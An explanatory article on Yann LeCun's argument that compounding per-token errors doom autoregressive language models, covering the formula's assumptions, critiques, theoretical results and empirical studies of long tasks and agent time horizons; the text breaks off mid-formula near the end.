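# LeCun's argument that compounding errors doom autoregressive language models

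## What does LeCun's argument say, and how has he put it since 2023?

Yann LeCun argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "doomed" because their errors compound. These models write their answers one small piece at a time. He reasons that each piece has some chance of being wrong and that the chances of getting each piece right multiply, so the probability of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

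LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta from 2018 to 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). The compounding-error argument is one of several he has made that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI.

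### From one token to n tokens

The pieces are called tokens, which are words or parts of words. LeCun explained how a model produces them in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system then draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats with the longer text. This kind of generation is called autoregressive because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote itself. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a critical essay on the argument, adds that the same fixed function runs at every step and that the model keeps no separate record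 of its reasoning.

The argument starts from a picture in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, where LeCun (2024) draws all possible token sequences as one large tree. The tree branches at every token, so a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ sequences of length n. A much smaller tree inside it holds only the correct answers. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model has written "The capital is". The token "Canberra" keeps the answer inside the smaller tree, and so does "the", since "the city of Canberra" could follow. "Sydney" takes the answer outside the smaller tree if the answer has to be right as it stands.

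LeCun calls the probability of leaving e. The first token stays inside the smaller tree with probability 1−e. If it does, the second stays inside with probability 1−e as well, so both stay inside with probability (1−e)². After n tokens:

P(correct) = (1−e)ⁿ

LeCun extends the argument from one token to n by assuming that the error rate e is the same at every position and that an answer that leaves the smaller tree of correct answers can't return to it. Most critics dispute one of these two assumptions.

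For small e, the formula is approximately exp(−en), so the chance of a correct answer halves about every ln 2 / e tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper that disputes the argument, gives the usual example of a 1% error rate, at which 100 tokens are all correct about 37% of the time. The table gives the results for other error rates and lengths.

| Per-token error rate (e) | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Half-life |
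|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun's slides count a token as three-quarters of a word, so the half-life is about 50 words when e is 1% and a little over 500 words when e is 0.1%. Cutting e tenfold therefore makes the half-life only about ten times longer, and for any fixed e above zero, the model nearly always fails if the answer is long enough.

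How much this matters in practice depends on the size of e. A model that made one fatal error in 95,000 tokens would still get a 10,000-token answer right nine times out of ten. LeCun gives no value for e in the 2023 post that made the argument famous or on the Harvard slide. The 1% figure comes from other people's illustrations. The formula implies that long enough answers will almost always be wrong, but finding the length at which this becomes a problem requires measuring e.

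### Forerunners

Researchers worried about compounding errors well before LLMs. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen analysed how errors can pile up in structured prediction, where a program has to produce many linked outputs, such as a grammatical label for each word of a sentence, and may use its earlier labels as input for later ones. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the best-known version of the analysis in 2010, for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. They showed that if the program errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow like εT², rather than the roughly εT one might expect. This is because a single mistake can carry the program into situations that the expert never met, which the training data therefore doesn't cover.

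Samy Bengio and colleagues raised the same worry about text in 2015. During training, a language model predicts each word from a passage that a human wrote, a method known as teacher forcing (*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, 2019). In use, the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still uses the term for the way one early error corrupts the input to every later step.

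In the older work, Ross and Bagnell count mistakes, and one mistake makes the next more likely. LeCun's formula gives only the probability that no fatal mistake has happened yet. In the imitation-learning account, errors compound because the training data contains too few mistakes and corrections, whereas LeCun blames token-by-token generation itself.

The split appears even among people who accept his conclusion. *Contra LeCun* quotes a commenter, Razied, who defends the argument with an example from chess. ChatGPT, asked to play and comment on a game, at some point writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not make that sort of error, so the model has never seen what should come after it, and it treats the false statement as true. Yet Razied also writes that the problem "is not coming from the autoregressive part". In Razied's view, a model trained on enough examples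 of its own mistakes being corrected could recover from them, though the dataset would have to be impossibly large. If Razied is right about the cause, the solution is different training, and the model can still write one token at a time.

Sources disagree about when LeCun first made the argument. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names LeCun's 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" as its most-cited statement. That looks doubtful, because LeCun's Harvard slides cite the 2022 paper for the AI architecture he proposes as an alternative. The only paper they cite beside the formula is a 2023 one by Dziri and colleagues, which tested models on multi-step problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* dates the argument to 2023, and so does *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024),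 which says researchers had argued it informally.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

LeCun first presented the formula publicly on Friday 24 March 2023, at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He argued "yes" with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning, against David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan. That weekend he posted the argument in a Twitter thread, with a link to his slides. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), preserves the text of the thread.

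It begins, "I have claimed that Auto-Regressive LLMs are exponentially diverging diffusion processes", so he had evidently made the claim before. He then defines e and gives the formula. He says training can make e smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", and that solving it would require making LLMs non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. In a follow-up he applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that had turned raw language models into usable chatbots by rewarding the answers people preferred. RLHF may reduce e, he writes, but the model still produces tokens autoregressively and so still diverges.

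This is the strongest form of the argument. It contains no mention of independence, and its conclusion is that the autoregressive procedure has to be abandoned.

LeCun repeated the argument through 2023. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), notes on a talk he gave that May, he said that autoregressive generation diverges exponentially from the correct answer and that this is "not fixable with current architecture". He also predicted that autoregressive LLMs would have a short shelf life. In July he used the formula again in a keynote at MIT, this time as the reason LLMs cannot become factual, according to a listener's notes titled *Objective-Driven AI*.

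LeCun first clearly qualified the argument in his March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, when asked about hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. He repeated the argument but called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman then asked whether models might be pulled toward the truth, since true statements should be well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, and gave a different argument. He said developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the rest are too numerous to cover. An uncommon prompt, or an ordinary one with a few words swapped into another language, can produce nonsense.

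That second argument may well be sound, but it does not depend on length. A strange prompt could cause an error in the first sentence of a reply as easily as in the fiftieth. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a single fixed e, because it implies a low error rate on familiar questions and a high one on unfamiliar ones.

LeCun was also loose with the mathematics in the interview. He said that the probability of a nonsensical answer "increases exponentially with the number of tokens", but in his own formula the probability of success falls exponentially. The probability of failure, 1−(1−e)ⁿ, at first rises roughly in a straight line, by about e per token, and then levels off towards 100%. An answer outside the set of correct answers is also not necessarily nonsense, since a ten-page report with one wrong date would be outside it. LeCun moved between two meanings of "correct" within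 a few sentences, although e will be fairly high if the word means flawless and could be far lower if it means merely reasonable.

The slide in his Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024, headed "Auto-Regressive Generative Models Suck!", says that autoregressive LLMs are doomed, cannot be made factual or non-toxic, and are not controllable. It gives the formula without the caveat about independence from the interview, and ends with "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." The remedy is vaguer than it was in 2023, because "a major redesign" could include many changes short of abandoning autoregression.

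By early 2025, LeCun was including the caveat when he presented the argument. In *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, a reply to his keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the developer MCnad reports that LeCun qualified the claim with "assuming independence of errors". The same words were on his slides for a seminar at NYU on 10 September 2025, as quoted by the marketing trade site PPC Land. They make the formula's rate of decay in correctness conditional on independent errors, but LeCun did not qualify his conclusion in the same way. The slide still called the models doomed and the problem not fixable without a major redesign.

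In 2026 LeCun leaves the formula out of several of his main statements. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), published in that year's winter and spring issue of *Daedalus*, James Manyika of Google asks him about the limitations of LLMs, and he lists three. The first is that exact prediction works badly on noisy physical data. The second is that LLMs have no world model, a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes after an action, and so cannot plan properly. The third is the long-tail argument from the Fridman interview, that training LLMs with expert answers for every possible question costs too much. He does not list compounding errors. When Manyika asks specifically about the autoregressive paradigm, LeCun still faults it, but on the grounds that a model which writes token by token does not search among possible answers for the best one.

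LeCun's slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), do not contain the formula or the word "doomed". They still include the advice, in capitals, that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on LLMs. In the lecture, he dismissed the industry's bet on human-level LLMs as "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

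His account of what the models can do did change. In the 2024 Harvard slides he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs were not good for. He opens the Brown slides by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but cannot clear a dinner table, and he adds that generative prediction "works great" for text. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he again said that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics but fall short on the physical world, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relayed a report in *The Korea Herald*.

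None of this is a retraction, and LeCun may have left out a slide only because of the audience or the time available. But the concession fits poorly with the formula. Programs and proofs are long, and a single wrong step can ruin them, so compounding errors should damage them more than most other outputs.

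## Does the formula show that long answers must fail?

The algebra behind (1−e)ⁿ is correct, as Miranda grants, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The argument can do without the assumption that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called very strong.

### The exact product

Let eₜ be the chance that token t takes the answer out of the tree of correct answers, given that every earlier token stayed inside. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The chance that all n tokens stay inside is then exactly

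P(correct) = (1−e₁)(1−e₂)…(1−eₙ)

This holds no matter how strongly the errors depend on one another, because each eₜ is conditional on the earlier tokens. LeCun's formula is the special case in which every eₜ equals e.

If eₜ never falls below some fixed level, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. With a minimum of 0.1%, for example, that chance is at most 0.999ⁿ. But if eₜ = 0.01/t², the risk is 1% at the first token, 0.25% at the second and 0.01% at the tenth. Every token still carries some risk, yet about 98% of answers are correct at any length. If eₜ = 0.01/t, the product does go to zero, but 93% of answers are correct at 1,000 tokens and 87% at a million. LeCun says that training can't eliminate e entirely, but he also needs to show that e stays above some fixed level as the answer gets longer.

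LeCun's remarks about unfamiliar prompts suggest one way the average eₜ could fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is 0.001% on the 80% of prompts that training covers and 1% on the rest. About 79% of all answers are still correct at 1,000 tokens and 72% at 10,000, because the answers that are still correct increasingly come from familiar prompts. A constant e equal to the initial average of 0.2% would leave 13% correct at 1,000 tokens and practically none at 10,000. The long tail of unfamiliar prompts therefore doesn't produce the exponential decline LeCun describes.

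### Can an answer recover?

LeCun also assumes that an answer can't return to the tree once it has left. This is true by his definition, since a token leaves the tree only if no continuation can make the answer correct. His argument therefore depends on which mistakes meet that definition.

Suppose a model writes, "The capital is Sydney. No, that's wrong, it's Canberra." A strict marker fails the answer at "Sydney", but a marker who cares only about the conclusion passes it. For the second marker, the answer never left the tree of correct answers, because it fails only if it ends with a mistake still uncorrected. The per-token error rate e is then much lower than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

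Miranda proposes a model with two states, on course and off course. At each step, a model that is on course has a chance a of going wrong, and a model that is off course has a chance r of recovering. If pₜ is the chance of being on course after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1−a)pₜ + r(1−pₜ)

In the long run, the chance that the model is on course settles at r/(a+r). With a 1% chance of error and a 20% chance of recovery at each step, the model is on course about 95% of the time at any length. The table shows other recovery rates with the same chance of error. The first row is LeCun's formula.

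| Chance of recovery per step | On course after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Even in the last row, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.004%. So recovery doesn't help when every token has to be right as written. A model that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo it by correcting itself in the next sentence.

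The two-state model also assumes that a and r stay constant. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same equation for rounds of revision, where constant rates are plausible because the model sees only its latest answer in each round. A model writing a long text sees all its earlier mistakes, which may make new ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which the risk is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. If the risk starts at 1% and the factor is 1.01, it reaches 2.7% at step 100 and 7.2% at step 200. The paper does not fit this formula to data, but such growth could outweigh a modest recovery rate.

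To settle the matter, Miranda proposes measuring how success changes with length in systems that have a verifier, an external check on whether each step is right. One such verifier is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When Lean rejects a step, the system can go back and try another. If the two-state model fits such systems better than (1−e)ⁿ, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". The important comparison would then be between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one. Miranda's post reports no results from this test.

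### How long is too long?

Even if errors are unrecoverable and e is constant, the formula rules out only answers beyond a certain length. Solving it for n gives the length at which a share s of answers is still correct:

n = ln s / ln(1−e)

A model gets half of its 10,000-token answers right if e is about 0.007%, or one unrecoverable error in about 14,400 tokens. It gets 99% of them right if e is about one in a million.

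*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the steps of a task, using LeCun's two assumptions, but draws a hopeful conclusion. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step makes the half-life ten times longer, but raises the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points. Progress on short tasks can therefore seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

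LeCun uses the same curve as Sinha and colleagues. To conclude that autoregressive models are doomed, he must also claim that e will stop falling while it is still too high for useful work, and nothing in the formula supports that claim.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* changes the formula itself, on the grounds that only some tokens carry much risk. "Key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context or outside knowledge, while grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, then

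P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)ᵏ × (1−e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. The result depends on how k grows with length. If it grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows like the square root of n, the decay is faster but still slower than exponential. If k stops growing, so does the risk from key tokens. The risk from the other tokens also has to fall quickly enough for its total to stay small.

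There is little evidence that k grows slowly. The paper's best figure is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key. But if that share is the same at every length, the decay is still exponential, only about eleven times slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, 40% of 1,000-token answers would be correct and 0.01% of 10,000-token answers. The paper also cites systems that compress their context by 99% and lose little accuracy, but that shows how little of a text a model may need to read, not how many risky choices it makes when writing one. The paper calls its model "descriptive" and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

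### Does a model drift away from what it knows?

None of this explains why e should be unable to fall below some level above zero. Razied, the commenter with the chess example, offers a reason that doesn't require a blunder like the one about the queen. He or she argues that each token the model adds makes the text slightly less like the human writing it was trained on, and that after enough tokens the model's predictions get worse.

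Razied also gives a mathematical version. A typical n-token text from the model is less probable, under the distribution of human text, than a typical human text by a factor of exp(−nτ). Here τ is the divergence between the two distributions plus the entropy of the model's text minus that of human text, where entropy measures how unpredictable a text is. τ can be negative, though Razied takes it to be positive. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a model of it that always writes "heads". The model's sequence has a probability of 0.6 per toss, while a typical sequence of real tosses has about 0.51, so the model's output is more probable even though it copies the coin poorly. Systems that favour the most likely tokens push text in this direction.

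An improbable text can also be correct. A proof of a new theorem may be unlike anything in the training data.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern attacked the argument more directly in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every visible mistake as unrecoverable. But as Razied pointed out, a model might correct itself for a while and still drift in a much longer text. Razied soon conceded that "doomed" was too strong, and expected some abilities, such as grammar, never to break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text.

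Theorists have since revisited Ross and Bagnell's result on imitation learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed a learner that tries to give the highest possible probability to an expert's choices. Developers use the same objective in the first stage of training a language model. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is at most

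8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

R is the highest possible score for the whole task, |Π| is the number of candidate models, N is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, and training on whole demonstrations limits the chance that they ever disagree. If that chance stays the same for longer demonstrations, the error rate per step has to fall as the length grows, whereas LeCun assumes a constant error rate e.

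The result requires the score for the whole task to stay within a fixed range. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers (the type of network behind most language models) do, or |Π| will grow with length. Finally, one of the candidate models must match the expert exactly, which is hard to believe when the "expert" is all the people who wrote the internet text that the model learns from.

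Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped that last condition in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and got a result much closer to LeCun's view. Even when a good model is available, next-token training can produce one whose error grows in proportion to the length of the text, until it reaches its maximum. Switching to another objective that sums losses on individual tokens can't, in general, remove this growth. A different method could avoid it in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm comes close to doing so, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

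This gives LeCun some theoretical support, but only for the worst case and only for imitation. Razied also limited the drift argument to systems trained purely by imitation. Developers now also train models on their own outputs and reward correct results, and these theorems don't cover that kind of training.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives the most explicit formal defence of exponential decay. It measures how far an answer has strayed from a reference answer and sets a limit on that distance. Small errors bring the answer closer to the limit, so a smaller further error is then enough to make it fail. The paper proves that an answer of L tokens has at most an exp(−εL) chance of success, with a further reduction for drift.

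The proof assumes that the risk of going over the limit is at least ε at every token, and that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Both assumptions are in dispute. The theorem adds a precise account of drift, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the risk never falls below ε.

The paper suggests why tasks might differ. Errors in code tend to stay local, and a verifier can often catch them from the part already written. Nobody can fully judge a line of a poem before the rest exists, because the poem depends on the whole. If this is right, LeCun can consistently say that LLMs are good at programming and still expect them to fail at other long texts. However, the mathematics does not prove this difference, because the bound for code also allows exponential decay.

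### What would checking cost?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that generating many answers and selecting the best is "incredibly wasteful", because the model has to run again for every candidate.

LeCun's objection is strong for work that nobody can check until it is finished, but weak if a verifier can check the work in parts. By his formula, if e is 1%, a system that checks only finished answers needs about 23,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 23 million tokens in total. If a verifier instead checks every 100 tokens and the model rewrites only the blocks that fail, the average total is about 2,700 tokens. These figures assume that the verifier is always right and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success.

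### A failure that isn't compounding

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) take a similar view in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They regard compounding errors as failures to carry out a plan, which might be repaired by a program that checks the work and backtracks. They worry instead that next-token training may never teach the model to plan.

They tested this with "path-star" graphs, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the route from the centre to that end. Only the first step requires a choice, and that choice is easy to work out by tracing the route back from the end.

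During training, though, the model is given the correct route so far each time it predicts the next point, so after the first step it can look up the one link that leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first step, which turns out not to be enough.

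The models learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. So on a five-armed graph, e₁ is about 80% and the later eₜ are close to zero. Accuracy falls to about 20% at the first step and hardly drops after that.

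Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program could get a working plan from such a model. That is too strong for this small task, where a program that rejected wrong routes would need only about five attempts on average. The conclusion is more convincing for tasks with many such choices, since ten in a row, with no feedback until the end, would take almost ten million attempts.

Changing the training helped. Models trained to write the route backwards solved the task. Models trained to predict the whole route without seeing any of it learned to solve some of the easier graphs, but most graphs were too hard.

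Later researchers confirmed the failure but disagreed about how far it extends. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again reports chance-level accuracy. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) made the task learnable with small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier points during training, though the models still struggled with larger graphs. Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training stayed at 50% on star graphs but began to work on branching trees, where models can't use the cheat. Training models to predict several tokens ahead worked better on both.

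The models that Frydenlund trained with hidden points still generate one token at a time. On these graphs, at least, the failure comes from how the models learn, and it can be fixed without giving up autoregressive generation.

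## Do language models' errors compound in practice?

The early evidence came from a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slides cite beside the formula. They tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on problems such as long multiplication and logic puzzles, and accuracy fell to almost nothing as the problems grew. But a model that fails a long multiplication may never have learned the method, so the result doesn't show whether compounding errors caused the failures.

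### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time.

These models had to answer without writing out any working. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To produce that result, a constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

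Accuracy could fall because the text grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding mistakes lowered accuracy even in those large models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total.

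Self-conditioning is worse than LeCun assumed, since his error rate e stays constant. But it affects his formula less than it first appears, because an answer has already failed once it contains an unrecoverable mistake, and later mistakes don't change that. The formula is affected by any decline in accuracy when the model has a history free of mistakes, and the largest models hardly showed such a decline over 100 turns. Self-conditioning is a bigger problem for the hope that models can recover, because making one mistake makes a model more likely to make another.

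Reasoning models did not show the effect. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all of them were right. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than probable continuations. Another is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Models without reasoning also did better when given only the latest few turns, which favours the second explanation. Telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably prevent the effect. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

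Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words in a single turn and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All of these models are from 2025.

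By the length formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The rate per token would be lower, for example about one in 100,000 if the model wrote ten tokens of working for each step.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, so the researchers also read through failed runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions and seeing the results. They judged that something like self-conditioning caused about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household chores. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective.

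### Do models correct their own mistakes?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how well models recover from mistakes by planting them in problems that ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. In one version of each test, the mistake was in the user's message. In the other, the same mistake was in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model had to continue.

Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training. On average, they reached the right answer about a third as often when the mistake was in their own text as when it was in the user's. Tsui calls this 64.5% shortfall the "self-correction blind spot". The models could evidently fix many of these mistakes, since they did so when the mistakes were in the user's text.

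Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on only 5,306 examples of this reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%.

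This supports Razied's view that the problem comes from training, not autoregression, since the fine-tuned model still generates one token at a time. It also counts against Razied's fear that teaching models to recover would take an impossibly large dataset, at least for mistakes as simple as most of Tsui's.

Models did much worse on mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case prompting them to look again would do little good. Earlier research that Tsui cites also found that models give poorer feedback on their own answers when they aren't told which answers are right. A verifier such as a test suite can supply that information, so how well a model corrects itself without one is probably a poor guide to how well it recovers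 with one.

### A million steps without an error

In late 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got a weak model through a very long task without a verifier (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models working alone had rarely got beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). The team used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

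Their system made a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every move. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model could not condition on a long record of its own mistakes. The system repeated the request until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw out replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were often confused. The error rate was around 0.1% for short replies and about 10% for very long ones.

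Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and, as a worst case, that all wrong replies agree with one another. A vote that requires a lead of k then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% and a required lead of three votes, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

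LeCun's formula still applies to the moves the system chose after voting. Voting made e extremely small with few votes per move, because the lead a move needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A task a thousand times longer would need only slightly more votes per move.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and the errors don't coincide. Both conditions held well here. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never made an error on the same move. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. By contrast, in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, voting helped a Gemma model only slightly, although that model had to answer without writing out any working.

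Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. A short conventional program could solve the same puzzle. Their experiment shows that a system can carry out a very long known procedure, but most long tasks don't come with a correct procedure or an obvious way to divide them up.

### How long can agents work?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measurements on more realistic tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues there introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They rated each task by how long a skilled human takes to do it, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

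In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the record had been doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

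In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

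The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

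Converting human minutes into tokens requires knowing how much an agent writes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. If it writes 20,000 tokens per task, LeCun's formula gives an e of about 0.0035%. If it writes two million, e is a hundred times smaller. Neither METR's horizons nor the steps in Sinha and colleagues' test measure e directly. Agents can also see when a program crashes and try again, so their success rates reflect a good deal of recovery from errors.

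### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The closest counterpart to LeCun's formula for agents comes from Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's original data fit a constant hazard rate reasonably well. The agent then has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, and if T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

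S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

A constant hazard rate also implies that the time horizon at 80% success is 32% as long as the horizon at 50%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

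Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

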